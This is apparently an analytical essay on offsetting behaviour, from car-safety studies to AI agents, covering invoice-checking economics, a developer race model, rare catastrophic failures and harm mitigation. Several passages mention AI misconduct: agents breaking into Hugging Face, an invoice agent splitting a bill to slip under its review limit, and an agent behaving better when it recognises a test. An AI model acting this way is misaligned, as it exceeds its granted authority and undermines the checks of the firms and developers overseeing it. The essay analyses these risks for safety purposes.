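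Later estimates mostly find a smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the direct effects of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or none. Interviewed for *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his own study "a primitive piece of work" and said the argument is now about how large the response is in particular cases.

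By contrast, *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The study followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, because national totals can't show whether safer cars changed how people drove or attracted careful drivers. Careful drivers were more likely to get both devices, and the analysis adjusted for this. Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving faster.

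For airbags, the failure to detect a safety benefit is weak evidence that drivers offset it. Engineers expected early airbags to cut the chance of injury by 20%, but the sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, and at most about a third of the cars had airbags. An effect of the expected size would have changed the count by about one.

Competition seems to make offsetting stronger. A study of Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have more to gain than commuters from driving a safer car faster, because it can improve their finishing position, whereas a commuter might only get home a few minutes earlier.

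The invoice firm's offset was larger than any of these. If it had kept checking when the failure rate fell to 0.5%, uncaught errors would have cost $0.50 per invoice, a gain of $1.50. Because it stopped checking, they cost $2.50, which cancelled 133% of the expected gain. A firm can stop watching its agent entirely and save $3 each time, whereas a driver with airbags still has to watch the road. This is a reason to expect more offsetting with AI agents than with cars, at least around the point where customers drop a check. Once customers have dropped every check and can't give the agent any more work, further improvement reduces harm by the full expected amount.

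### When safety research backfires

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe apply similar reasoning to developers in a 2022 working paper on competition to build AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model, in which companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. Each company may respond by building a more capable and riskier system to beat its rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

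In the model, total risk ends up higher than before only if the breakthrough also works at every level of performance and the rule that determines who wins the race takes a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions quite restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely in practice. In the related model by Jensen and colleagues, developers also offset only part of the safety gain when safety became cheaper.

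Companies that already build the most capable system they can afford can't respond to better safety by building a more capable one, so safety improvements always reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because cautious companies build less capable systems than they can afford and can increase capability as safety improves. If the research also made more capable systems affordable, companies would build them, which would offset some of the reduction in risk.

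The case of a developer without rivals shows why the range of a safety method matters. Suppose the developer's business is worth 10, each unit of extra performance adds 1, and a disaster would leave it with nothing. If x is the extra performance and S measures how good its safety methods are, the chance of disaster is x/S. The developer maximises its expected value, (10 + x)(1 − x/S), so it chooses x = (S − 10)/2 when S is above 10.

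| Quality of safety methods (S) | Extra performance chosen | Risk of disaster | Risk if extra performance can't exceed 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 40 | 15 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 80 | 35 | 44% | 19% |
| 160 | 75 | 47% | 9% |

Without a limit on performance, each improvement in methods makes disaster more likely, because better methods help with the most ambitious systems as much as with modest ones. The developer accepts the added risk because the expected value of its business also rises. Outsiders who would suffer in the disaster but own no part of the business would not accept it. With a performance limit of 15, the risk rises at first and then falls as methods improve.

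This model's assumptions were chosen to produce a bad result: performance has no running cost, and each additional unit of it is worth as much as the last. The model still suggests that research is more likely to reduce risk if it improves the safety of systems that companies were going to release anyway, and more likely to increase it if it mainly makes companies willing to release systems they would otherwise have held back.

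### Rare and severe failures

Averages work well for invoice errors, which cause many small losses that a firm can learn from, but badly for a failure that must never happen. In Critch's example of a million consequential operations, if each is independently safe with probability p, the chance that all are safe is p to the power of one million.

| Chance that each operation is safe | Chance that all 1,000,000 are safe |
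|---|---|
| 99.999% | 0.005% |
| 99.9999% | 37% |
| 99.99994% | 55% |
| 99.999999% | 99% |

Critch's figure of 99.99994% allows less than one failure in 1.6 million operations, a rate that ordinary testing can't confirm. A tester would need to see about five million operations without a failure, five times the million in question, to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. A thousand clean trials would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million. Critch adds that the setting may change between the controlled trials and the later operations, so even those thousand trials may be weak evidence of later reliability.

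*Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers can argue that an AI system is safe, objects to treating dangerous acts by many AI systems as independent, because developers notice failed attempts and react. Suppose a million operations would produce an average of ten attempts at something catastrophic, and one attempt in ten succeeds. If nobody reacts, the chance of catastrophe is about 63%. If every failed attempt is visible and developers withdraw all the systems after the first, the chance falls to about 10%, because the catastrophe happens only if the first attempt succeeds. The objection is sound when people can see the failures and withdraw the systems in time. Copies of one model may also fail together, as when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

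Customers use an agent's record on ordinary work to decide how much authority to grant it, but a good record is only weak evidence that it will avoid such failures. Suppose the invoice agent's failure rate on small invoices falls from 0.1% to 0.0075%. Under the checking rule, the firm can raise the limit on unreviewed payments from $3,750 to $50,000. Now suppose a fraudster tries once a year to redirect a $50,000 payment, and the agent falls for it half the time. The agent's record doesn't show this weakness, because nobody had bothered to attack the small payments.

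While the clerk reviewed large payments and caught 80% of errors, the expected loss from fraud was $5,000 a year, compared with $25,000 without her. If the firm has 10,000 small invoices a year and each error costs $500, the improvement saves about $4,600 on those invoices but adds $20,000 in expected fraud losses a year. Fraudsters who learn that an agent now pays large bills by itself may also try more often.

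In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) describe an extreme case of this pattern. They compare AI safety to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. If an AI system will certainly cause a disaster one day, safety measures that postpone the disaster until the system is more powerful make it worse.

The conclusion depends on failure being certain. If chalk gives the climber a good chance of reaching the top, refusing it may be the crueller choice. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become good enough, because it relies on fallible people and devices and because each improvement is harder to make as safety approaches perfection. They may be right about systems of unlimited power. But an invoice agent can lose no more than its bank account allows, and its owner can decide how much to keep there.

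### Improving the properties that limit harm

One reply to the climber argument is to put a net under the climber, which Cappelen and colleagues call mitigation. For an agent, this means improving bounded severity directly instead of waiting for a lower failure rate to make severe failures rare. They think mitigation also faces serious difficulties, including that whoever builds the safeguard is fallible. Still, a safeguard that works only some of the time is worth having.

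Suppose the bank can recover 90% of any misdirected payment, so that an error costs the firm $50 instead of $500. With an agent that fails on 2% of invoices, the firm would stop checking, and errors would cost an average of $1.00 per invoice instead of the original $2.00. Cutting the failure rate to 0.2% while leaving the loss at $500 would give the same average. But recovery also works on failures that nobody anticipated, such as the yearly fraud, while the lower failure rate might apply only to the kinds of invoice the developer tested.

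Better confidence scores can reduce harm even when a system's work is no more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the 76% reliability target. A developer comparing only accuracy would have judged the two systems almost equally good.

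How much harm the scores prevent depends on what the firm does with the time they save. In the earlier example, the scores split 10,000 invoices into 8,000 with a 0.25% error rate and 2,000 with a 9% error rate. Checking only the risky group once saved money but let through 56 errors, compared with 40 when the clerk checked everything. After that check, 1.8% of the risky invoices still contain an error. This is above the 0.75% threshold, so a second check is worth its $3. If the second clerk doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first, only about 27 errors get through in total. Compared with checking every invoice once, the total cost falls from $50,000 to about $25,600, and harm falls by a third.

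Developers can also test these properties deliberately. They could stage 1,000 attempts at payment fraud in a week, while the firm would take 1,000 years to encounter that many. If the agent refused them all, the developer could be 95% confident that it falls for fewer than 0.3% of such attempts, provided the staged attempts resemble real ones and the agent doesn't behave better because it recognises a test. Processing 1,000 more ordinary invoices would show almost nothing about how it handles fraud.

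Scope adherence matters because the customer's other limits depend on it. A firm might let its agent pay up to $188 without review, expecting to lose no more than that on any one mistake. An agent trying to finish the job could split a $1,000 bill into six payments, each below the limit, and send them all to the wrong account. A daily cap would reduce the loss, but an agent that kept to the purpose of its permissions would have sent the bill to the clerk for review.
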